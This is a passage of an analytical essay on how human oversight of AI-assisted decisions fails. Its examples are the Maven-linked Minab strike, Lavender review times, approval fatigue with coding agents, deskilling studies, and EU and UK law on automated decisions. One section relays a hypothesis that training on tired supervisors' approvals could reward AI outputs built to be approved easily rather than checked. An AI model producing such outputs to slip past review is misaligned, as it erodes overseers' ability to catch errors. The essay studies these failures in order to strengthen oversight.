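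The role of AI is the most disputed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Central Command declined in March to discuss it. The same month, officials told the *New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view, and Lawfare blamed a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI.

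By the autumn, people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry were giving reporters a different account, saying that Maven had recommended the school, among other sites, for attack on the first day and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. According to 凤凰网, some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

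If that account is right, staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, which is an omission error of the kind Parasuraman and Manzey found in experiments. The supplier maintained that producing such warnings was never its job. The explanations would also be compatible, since the database was wrong before Maven read it, vetting might have exposed the mistake, and trust in Maven could explain why people felt less need to vet.

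A disaster like this can happen without AI. A wrong entry in the same database could have led to the same strike even with paper maps. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed mistakes by overwhelmed personnel. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He expects AI that merely copies existing military tasks to speed up such errors.

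Defense One concludes from the Minab strike that Maven let targeting move faster than people could validate the targets. That is plausible for the campaign as a whole but poorly supported for Minab, where the mistake had gone uncorrected for years, through several reviews. More time on the day of the strike would have helped only if somebody had used it to check a recent image or a different database.

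Several facts would show whether the human review was real, and none of them is public:

- how many people reviewed the first day's targets, and how long they spent on each
- whether they saw the date of the satellite image or only the label "military"
- whether they could see the analyst's note from 2019, or knew that such notes existed outside the database
- how many of Maven's recommendations they rejected

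David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final call at Minab. He is probably right, but a person can make the final call without any information that would lead her to refuse.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automatic comparison with public maps might well have identified the school, and a computer can run one on 1,000 targets without getting tired. But if staff already assumed that Maven would warn them about old data, a system that sometimes does will make that assumption more natural. Staff will need to know which kinds of error it doesn't check for.

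### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Nobody has published a review time for Iran, but there is a reported one for Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, even though they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

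The Israeli military disputes this picture, and Chatham House quotes it describing such systems as "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The 20-second figure comes from anonymous officers and may not be typical of the whole war.

If the figure is accurate, the content of the check is even more troubling than its length. About ten of every 100 people marked by the system would be there by mistake, and confirming that a target is male removes only the women among those ten. A man who has the same name as a militant, or a militant's old phone, would pass even if the officer spent ten minutes on the check.

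The two cases show different weaknesses. In Gaza, according to the officers, the system had a known and fairly high error rate, and the check was too narrow to correct it. At Minab, the error may have been rare, and the reviewers didn't look at the information that would have exposed it. Slower review alone would not have fixed either problem.

### Approving an agent's requests

The same problem arises in ordinary offices that use AI agents. Many agents need a person's approval before they change a file or run a command. After dozens of harmless requests, people may start approving new ones without reading them, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

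Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests a day and one in 500 would do serious harm. A user who approves 93% of them refuses three or four a day and sees a dangerous one about every ten working days. She could catch all of the dangerous requests or none of them and still have the same approval rate.

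Another Anthropic study that year, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that experienced users often stopped approving individual steps. New users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in, which is closer to Sheridan's supervisory control.

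This may be a sensible way to write software, where tests expose many mistakes within minutes and a programmer can restore the previous version. It works less well in a ministry, where an official who lets an agent send out benefit decisions and plans to interrupt if something looks wrong may learn of a mistake only when somebody appeals.

### Whether volume reaches the top

Even a minister who decides one budget a year can have too little time to review it, because the budget bundles many smaller choices. If she sets aside a 40-hour week for 40 hospital regions, she has an hour for each. But if the plan has 10,000 lines, she has about 14 seconds per line, which is less than the officers in Gaza reportedly had per target.

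She will look at the total, the largest changes and perhaps a sample of lines, and leave the rest to officials, who may leave it to the system. Whether a sample catches errors depends on how common they are. If 10% of the lines are wrong, a thorough check of 50 random lines will almost certainly find at least one error. If one line in 1,000 is disastrous, the same check has a 5% chance of finding it. Random checks could therefore have exposed Lavender's reported error rate but would probably have missed the school in Minab.

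Volume can also distract senior leaders from asking whether hitting 13,000 targets will win the war. Only they can answer that question, because reviewers are asked only whether each target is legitimate. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Even a perfect review of every target would not have corrected a strategy that measured progress by the number of targets. By July, according to officials' accounts cited by O'Connor, Cooper was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November.

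Time pressure at the top is partly self-imposed, because whoever sets the pace and the staffing also sets the time for each check. A government chooses to strike 1,000 targets on the first day or to send a regulation for review within 30 days. A commander with 50 reviewers working 12-hour days, who wants two hours of checking on every target, can approve 300 targets a day. To strike 1,000, she needs about 167 reviewers or must accept checks of 36 minutes. She can make that choice weeks in advance, without examining any targets herself.

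## How decision-makers lose skill and understanding

Giving reviewers more time helps only if they still know how to judge what they are reviewing. People learn this mostly by doing the work themselves, and AI systems now do a growing part of it. An organisation can lose skills it already has, lose its understanding of the present situation, or fail to train the next generation.

| What goes | Example from the invented health ministry | How fast | What would restore it |
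| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practised skill | An economist who used to build forecasts can no longer build a good one | Months or years | Practice |
| Current understanding | An economist who still could has not followed this year's figures | Days or weeks | Reading and asking questions |
| Training of successors | New economists never learn to build one | As long as the older staff take to leave | Years of teaching, if anyone can still teach |

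The speeds are rough, but they show why one remedy won't work for every kind of loss. A skilled economist can get up to date with a week's preparation, but a beginner can't become a forecaster in that time. The experiments are mostly about skill and current understanding. There is much less evidence on the loss of successors, which may be the hardest to reverse.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, covered all three losses in five pages. She was writing mainly about process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by. Her argument runs as follows:

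1. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they can't. She must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
2. Taking over requires practised skill, which fades with disuse. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots it in both directions. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
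3. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves. People recall best what they use often, and they acquire this knowledge only by acting and seeing the result.
4. The operator needs a picture of what the plant is doing now. On manually run plants, some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early to form one. Somebody who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.
5. The process has probably gone wrong by the time she takes over, so she needs more skill than usual when she has less.
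6. The first people to watch automated plants had previously run them by hand. Their successors will not have done so.

She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice.

Bainbridge also doubted that watching was an easier job than operating. A company installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. The operator can't redo the calculations in time and can judge only whether the results seem acceptable. It is unclear how human judgement can be good enough for this if it wasn't good enough to make the decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Officials who initial every page of a budget can probably do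 so without noticing what it says.

The argument applies only partly to a minister, who has no manual skill to lose, usually has days to catch up on the facts, and can reject a plan for its priorities alone. But the points about knowledge and successors apply almost unchanged to her economists. If they learned how hospitals respond to budget cuts from their own failed forecasts, their replacements won't learn the same thing by reading the system's forecasts.

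Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and ran no experiment for the paper. She raised the point about successors as a concern and gave no data for it.

### Taking over after a failure

In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem with a navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, helped participants and then failed. Participants made decisions more slowly after the failure, and the slowdown was associated with a poor grasp of the situation. The amount of control they had kept made a major difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had stopped working on the problem and were just receiving answers. A laboratory task is too short for much skill to fade, so the study is evidence about people's understanding during the task rather than about loss of skill.

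Later experiments gave mixed results, and most were small. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely that ranking matched the ranking of the results. Scores could range from −1, if the result always fell with more automation, to 1, if it always rose.

| Result | Experiments | Average score |
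| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Grasp of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help until it failed. The trade-off looked much sharper in the six experiments where automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, with scores of 0.68 while it worked and −0.90 after it broke down. A ministry takes the same step when its system goes from supplying only a forecast to recommending a plan.

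That −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The scores also record only the direction of an effect, not its size, so a one-second delay could count as much as a one-minute delay. Most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt such predictions for complex systems, which they say differ in kind from simple ones.

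Another problem in applying the results to a minister is that the automation in these experiments stopped, and participants had to do the task themselves. A system that drafts budgets is more likely to fail by producing a plausible plan with a mistake in it. Nobody tells the minister to take over, so she first has to notice the mistake. The experiments are closer to a case where a supplier withdraws a model a month before the budget is due.

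### What airline pilots forgot

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether airline pilots still had the skills that automation had taken over. Sixteen pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various aids switched off. They had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of that time in aircraft with navigation computers.

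The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. Only two said they practised with all the aids off at least sometimes, but the group generally kept to their course and altitude. They had the most trouble holding the right speed during the busy climb after an abandoned landing.

Navigation without the computer went much worse. All the pilots had learned it in training, but none had kept practising it. Only one completed the arrival, the approach and the abandoned landing without a significant error. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud, and then failed to descend to it. Three went below the minimum permitted height.

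The researchers also disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults. Almost every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what:

- When one altimeter lagged, five pilots didn't check the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.
- When every airspeed reading was false, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, and half of the 16 set it off at least four times.

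Pilots who had practised puzzling readings in their regular training did no better.

High-level decisions mostly involve the kind of work these pilots found hard, such as keeping track of a plan, anticipating the next step and explaining figures that don't fit. A minister might similarly think the forecast for the north is odd but not know which other figure to check.

The study doesn't prove that the pilots had declined, because the researchers tested them only once and had no earlier scores. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. But Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. Well-learned hand-eye skills had held up, but thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

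Paying close attention might slow the loss of skill. Among 16 pilots, those whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The estimate is imprecise because the sample is so small, and a correlation can't show whether the wandering caused the errors or the reverse. If attention does preserve skill, economists could keep some of theirs by following the system's forecast step by step, without building their own forecast every year.

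### Detection rates before and after AI

The best-known evidence on AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such software routinely. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after.

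| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, so its size is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

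The association with AI could still have another cause, because the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists changes over time, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, according to HMP Global Learning Network, but the association with AI remained in a statistical model that included age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

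Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They each performed about 34 colonoscopies without AI in the later period, so they were still practising. Three months is also a short time for an expert to forget what an adenoma looks like. The doctors may have searched less carefully once they were used to software pointing things out. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, suspected that over-reliance was part of the cause, according to Rogelberg (2025) in *Fortune*. A bad habit may be much quicker to reverse than lost skill, but three months of data can't show whether the rate recovered.

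Other evidence from the same field is more encouraging. An editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls its results a "reassuring signal". The software could plausibly teach doctors by showing them growths they missed. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which reports a prospective trial, says evidence on either effect is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians and found only the Polish study.

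### Self-reports and tests

For managers, most of the evidence is self-reported. In a 2025 survey of knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, those with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking. This doesn't show that their ability declined. Someone who puts less thought into routine emails may not have lost any skill, and people who dislike critical thinking may be keener on AI to begin with.

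Researchers have also measured reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This evidence doesn't rely on self-reports, but brain activity during a task is a poor guide to how well someone would judge a merger without help.

A proper test of how regular AI use affects managers' unaided judgement would let them use AI for some months, take it away and compare their decisions with those of a group that never had it. The Nvidia experiment, in which executives revised their forecasts after consulting ChatGPT, measured only the effect of advice on one forecast.

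A randomised trial published in 2026 tested a related effect, whether programmers learn less when they use AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant, and then gave them all a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and they had not finished the work significantly faster. The trial covered a single short session, so it can't show whether they would have caught up later.

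### People who never learned

That result is about learning a skill, and losing one may call for a different amount of worry. The pilots who could still fly by hand had all learned to do so thoroughly before relying on automation. Casner and colleagues warned that their findings might no longer hold if airlines reduced that early training.

Offices often train people by giving them the tasks that AI now does best. A junior economist at a ministry, for example, cleans the data, builds a small forecast and hears from a senior colleague why it is wrong. If AI produces the forecast instead, both save time, but she loses that chance to learn.

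The effect could take years to appear. Suppose the ministry has 20 economists who have built forecasts by hand, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and no one else learns how. About ten would remain after seven years and about four after 15. The ministry's forecasts may look excellent throughout, because the AI system makes them.

AI would also make an institution's usual signs of competence less reliable. Yao (2026) points out in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that institutions have long treated a good essay or policy memo as evidence that its author understood the subject. A ministry that promotes people for well-argued memos may now be promoting people who can't defend their arguments. Yao calls the wider problem "capacity dissolution", in which the work stays good while people lose the ability to explain, contest or repair it.

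This is a more useful standard than whether people could do all the work themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* asks whether the person in the loop could still do the job without AI. Its example is a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may lose the ability to sense a strategic omission. The question makes sense for the lawyer, who used to draft contracts. But most health ministers would have failed the same test before computers existed, because they never knew how to forecast hospital demand and relied on people who did. By Yao's argument, that dependence is acceptable, provided enough people around the minister can still explain and challenge the forecast.

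### What a minister has to lose

People who make strategic decisions may lose less skill to AI than pilots lose to automation, because they may have less to begin with. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a system behaves only through use and feedback. If that is right, a minister who divided three budgets but left office before the results came in can't have learned much about how to divide a budget.

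But she does practise other parts of the job. She questions officials several times a week, notices who avoids an answer, and finds out quickly whether a colleague will support a plan. Regular use and fast feedback help her build these skills, but she could lose them if a system's briefing replaces the Monday meeting. Her economists have more analytical skill to lose, since they work on forecasts all year and can check some of them against later figures.

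A real loss could also escape notice. Even with 1,443 colonoscopies, the Polish researchers' estimate of a 6-point drop had a wide margin of error. A cabinet that made 50 major decisions a year would need about 29 years to make that many. Researchers would also have no clear measure of success, such as finding an adenoma, because people disagree about which decisions were good. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) argues, mainly about the military, that many of the human qualities behind good judgement can't be quantified. If so, no test would fully capture their decline, which also makes it hard for anyone to show that a decline is under way.

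A ministry can still test parts of the job. It could, for instance, leave a hospital out of a practice budget and see whether the minister's team finds the error and can explain what caused it. This would show whether the team can catch such errors, though it would not measure wisdom.

### Caveats that disappear on the way up

Even a skilled minister can approve a bad plan if the reasons for doubt never reach her. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) proposes a theory of how this happens. Several people and systems may summarise the analysis in turn before an executive signs. Each summary may leave out important assumptions, doubts and dissent, a loss Hill calls "qualification attrition".

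In his example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that option A is best if demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. After a series of summaries, the paper describes option A simply as optimal. Each summary may have been reasonable, with no obvious mistake. But before committing the organisation, the executive should know more than she is able to find out, understand and challenge.

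The loss can build up quickly. If an analysis starts with ten important caveats and passes through four successive summaries that each keep 80% of them, about four reach the executive. These figures are invented, and summaries don't drop caveats at random, since a good official fights to keep the most important ones.

Hill's theory concerns current understanding, not skill decay, and it doesn't depend on AI, since human officials have always shortened papers. He argues that AI can make the problem worse by adding more summaries that look complete, and adding them faster. But AI could also shorten the chain of summaries by briefing the minister directly from the analysts' report. One summary would then replace several human ones, and she could ask the system for every assumption it left out.

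Hill presents this as theory and proposes ways to test it. Researchers could compare successive drafts of a recommendation, record which caveats vanish, and then ask the executive what the plan depends on. The theory predicts that a wider gap leads to less well-founded commitments, even when the analysis is equally good and people trust their tools appropriately. If that prediction fails, Hill accepts that his work would be only a useful synthesis of existing ideas. The theory describes a familiar office problem well, but until someone runs those tests, there is no estimate of how common the problem is.

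### An overseer who gets worse at overseeing

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the stronger claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise AI agents have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and build up knowledge, so their judgement weakens and beginners may never develop it. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements.

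They also suggest that training on human ratings could create a feedback loop, even if no developer intends it. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, the training rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, and these make careful supervision even harder.

The loop seems more plausible for office software than for government cabinets. A minister approving one budget a year would hardly affect a model's training, while millions of approvals by programmers and clerks might. The minister could then receive summaries in a style that those programmers and clerks had approved. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as a possibility and don't measure whether it occurs.

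The paper also responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise along the way, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but the argument about speed leaves out that better agents can also explain their work better and flag when they are uncertain. The paper is most persuasive on attention, where the older automation research is strong. Its case for lasting loss of skill relies more on self-reports and early findings.

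### Why Go players got better

Professional Go players began to play better after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game in 2016. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a program stronger than any human to score more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before.

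The timing makes AI the most likely cause, though the study didn't compare players who had the programs with similar players who didn't. Whatever the cause, the study shows that people don't have to get worse at a task once machines do it better.

Unlike the minister, the players have to choose every move themselves under tournament rules. They use the programs to prepare and to study their mistakes, so they get as much practice as before and more feedback. In the health ministry, the system drafts the plan and people react to it, so they get less practice and may get no more feedback. Economists could work more like Go players by making their own forecast first and then comparing it with the system's. This would help with questions that later figures can settle, such as how long the waiting lists will be. It would help less with deciding how much rural access should count, because no program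 can score that answer as it scores a move in Go.

People can also use the time they save to build other skills. If the system saves the ministry's economists three working days on each of 40 regions, they gain 120 days a year. The economists could spend that time visiting hospitals and learning things that the records omit, such as which wards can't find nurses. But people may not use the time this way. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the navigation computer was working, compared with 5% when it wasn't. A finance ministry might also respond to the 120 days saved by cutting half a post.

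## Who is held responsible, and what the law requires of the human

An economist who spots a mistake in an AI-drafted budget still has to decide whether to object. If she overrules the system and is wrong, she will have to explain herself, but if she lets the budget through and it fails, she can say that everyone relied on the same software. Having the skill and time to check the budget does little good if objecting hurts her career, and the law has only partly addressed this problem.

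### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the idea to automation. Her "moral crumple zone" is the person nearest a failure, who takes the blame despite having had little control over the system that failed. This protects the system and its makers rather than the human.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits the pattern. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. US safety investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classed her as a pedestrian, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. They also found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded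 guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that rarely requires intervention, a job people are known to do badly.

In government, the person who sets a system's goal may not be the one who takes the blame. When Britain cancelled school exams in 2020, its exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust teachers' predicted grades. The education secretary had told Ofqual to keep results in line with earlier years. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. After protests, the government abandoned the grades, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". The head of Ofqual and the education department's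 top civil servant left their posts, while the education secretary stayed for another year.

Ministers can't always pass blame down like this. The whole Dutch government resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits scandal. Suppliers may find it easier. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that powerful developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to organisations that use their systems but are often in a worse position to spot the risks.

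### The price of overruling the system

The EDPS warns that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Suppose an official expects one unit of blame for a bad result if she follows the system and four if she overrules it, and that her alternative is right whenever the system is wrong. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that the system is wrong, her expected blame is 0.7 units for following it and 1.2 for overruling it. To minimize blame, she signs a plan that she believes is probably mistaken. She would have to be more than 80% sure that the system was wrong before overruling it, compared with 50% if the blame were equal.

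She may not get any credit for being right, either. If she stops a bad hospital closure, nobody can be certain that it would have done harm. The system's recommendation stays on file, where people can consult it if things go badly.

Two experiments have tested how outsiders assign this blame to doctors. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI had advised standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had advised something unusual, they did not judge the doctor less harshly for rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment than for accepting it.

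In 2025 Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 people to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The results below are for a missed bleed in the brain.

| What the participants heard | Share siding against the radiologist |
| --- | --- |
| The AI had flagged the bleed | 73% |
| There was no AI | 56% |
| The AI had missed it too | 50% |
| The AI had flagged it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% |

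The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants judged the radiologist more harshly for overruling the AI. The difference between agreeing with the AI and having no AI was too small to be reliable. The asymmetry therefore seems to come mostly from a penalty for overruling the AI rather than protection from agreeing with it. Telling participants about the false alarms removed the penalty in this version, but reduced it much less in a second version about lung cancer.

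Members of the public made these judgements about invented lawsuits, so they don't measure what doctors or officials do. They also concern questions with a right answer, which a minister's choice of priorities doesn't have. Following the AI may even be a greater political risk for her than overriding it, since an opponent could effectively attack her by saying "she let a computer close our hospital". Her junior economist, who is more likely to notice the error, has no such protection.

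### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The best-known legal rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

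The word "solely" is the article's weak point. Read literally, it would let a bank avoid the article by paying someone to confirm 300 automated refusals a day without reviewing them.

The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender a negative score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it worked, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it called a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case saw a gap in the law. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

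The Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that this conclusion depended on the lender's behaviour, because a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, the court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

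This comes closer to a legal test of real authority than anything else in European law. The judges focused on the score that settled the outcome rather than the party that formally made the decision. But they set no threshold for how often a lender must follow the score. The score is pretty clearly the decision if a bank refuses 98 of every 100 low scorers, but this is much less clear if it refuses 60, and an outsider would need the bank's override rate to argue the point.

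But the rule only covers decisions about individuals. It doesn't cover the health ministry's budget, even though that budget may affect how long millions of people wait for an operation.

Article 22 of the GDPR could change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. However, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states appeared to drop the change. The part of the package that became law in July 2026 did not amend the GDPR.

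### What the AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act is more specific about the human. Its oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including some used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended this year, requires suppliers to provide these systems in a form that enables the people overseeing them to do five things:

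- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely with a button or something similar

Almost all of these requirements are about making oversight possible, so an overseer who never rejects anything hasn't necessarily broken a rule, and neither has her employer. A supplier might try to meet the second requirement with an on-screen warning, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the regulator's dilemma between checklists, which are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, and proper experiments on each system, which are expensive.

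The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That would rule out a clerk who isn't allowed to say no, but it doesn't protect one who gets a bad appraisal for saying no. McClune (2026) makes this complaint in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, arguing that the Act requires a person who can override the system while the systems penalise that person.

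Neither article applies yet. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for most of the uses above, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A welfare office that buys a system today could therefore use it for more than three years before these duties apply.

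The Act's only general duty on staff competence now in force concerns "AI literacy", and the same regulation weakened it. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must take measures to support its development. Lawmakers made the change because they thought the stricter duty was too heavy for smaller firms.

Even when the oversight rules apply, they won't cover most high-level decisions. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets a benefit, but not how much the country spends on benefits. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover software like Maven.

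### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. The new version drops the general prohibition, except for decisions based on sensitive information such as health records, and relies on safeguards instead. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) describes the safeguards in Article 22C, in force since 5 February 2026. People subject to a significant, solely automated decision have the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

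A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The statute doesn't define "meaningful". It requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets a minister specify by regulation which cases count.

That is an improvement on "solely", because a person's token approval no longer exempts a decision from the rules. But, as Huq points out, the safeguards don't apply once human involvement is meaningful, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. A claimant's right under Article 22C to contest a refusal therefore depends on how carefully an official considered her case, which she is unlikely to know.

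In *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, offers a fuller test. He suggests that an official could lawfully use such a system if her oversight was more than a token gesture, she had the authority and competence to change the decision, and she considered all the relevant data. He was discussing older rules on official discretion, not Article 22C, but a court could easily use his test to interpret "meaningful".

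### The duty to inquire

Those older rules matter more for high-level decisions because they bind ministers making policy. Under one of them, only the person to whom Parliament gives a power may use it. In *Lavender* (1970), a housing minister refused permission to dig gravel on farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. Sales cites the case for the principle that officials may take advice as long as nobody dictates the decision to them. He also doubts that a power to delegate to a human automatically covers delegation to a machine. Albania's Constitutional Court similarly held that a technological tool cannot transfer public powers.

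A second rule, set out by Lord Diplock in *Tameside* (1976), requires a decision-maker to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools and had only a few months to select pupils for them. The education secretary thought this was impossible because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so he ordered the council to adopt the previous council's comprehensive scheme. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. He knew about the teachers' threat but had never established whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

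Huq argues that when AI materially influences a decision, the duty should extend to whether the system is suitable and reliable. For the invented health ministry, that might mean asking how last year's forecast compared with actual admissions, and whether anyone had tested the system on regions like the north. A later judgment, *Balajigari*, supports this argument. The court held that relevant information matters more the wider an official's discretion is, which makes it especially important in budgeting, where discretion is among the widest.

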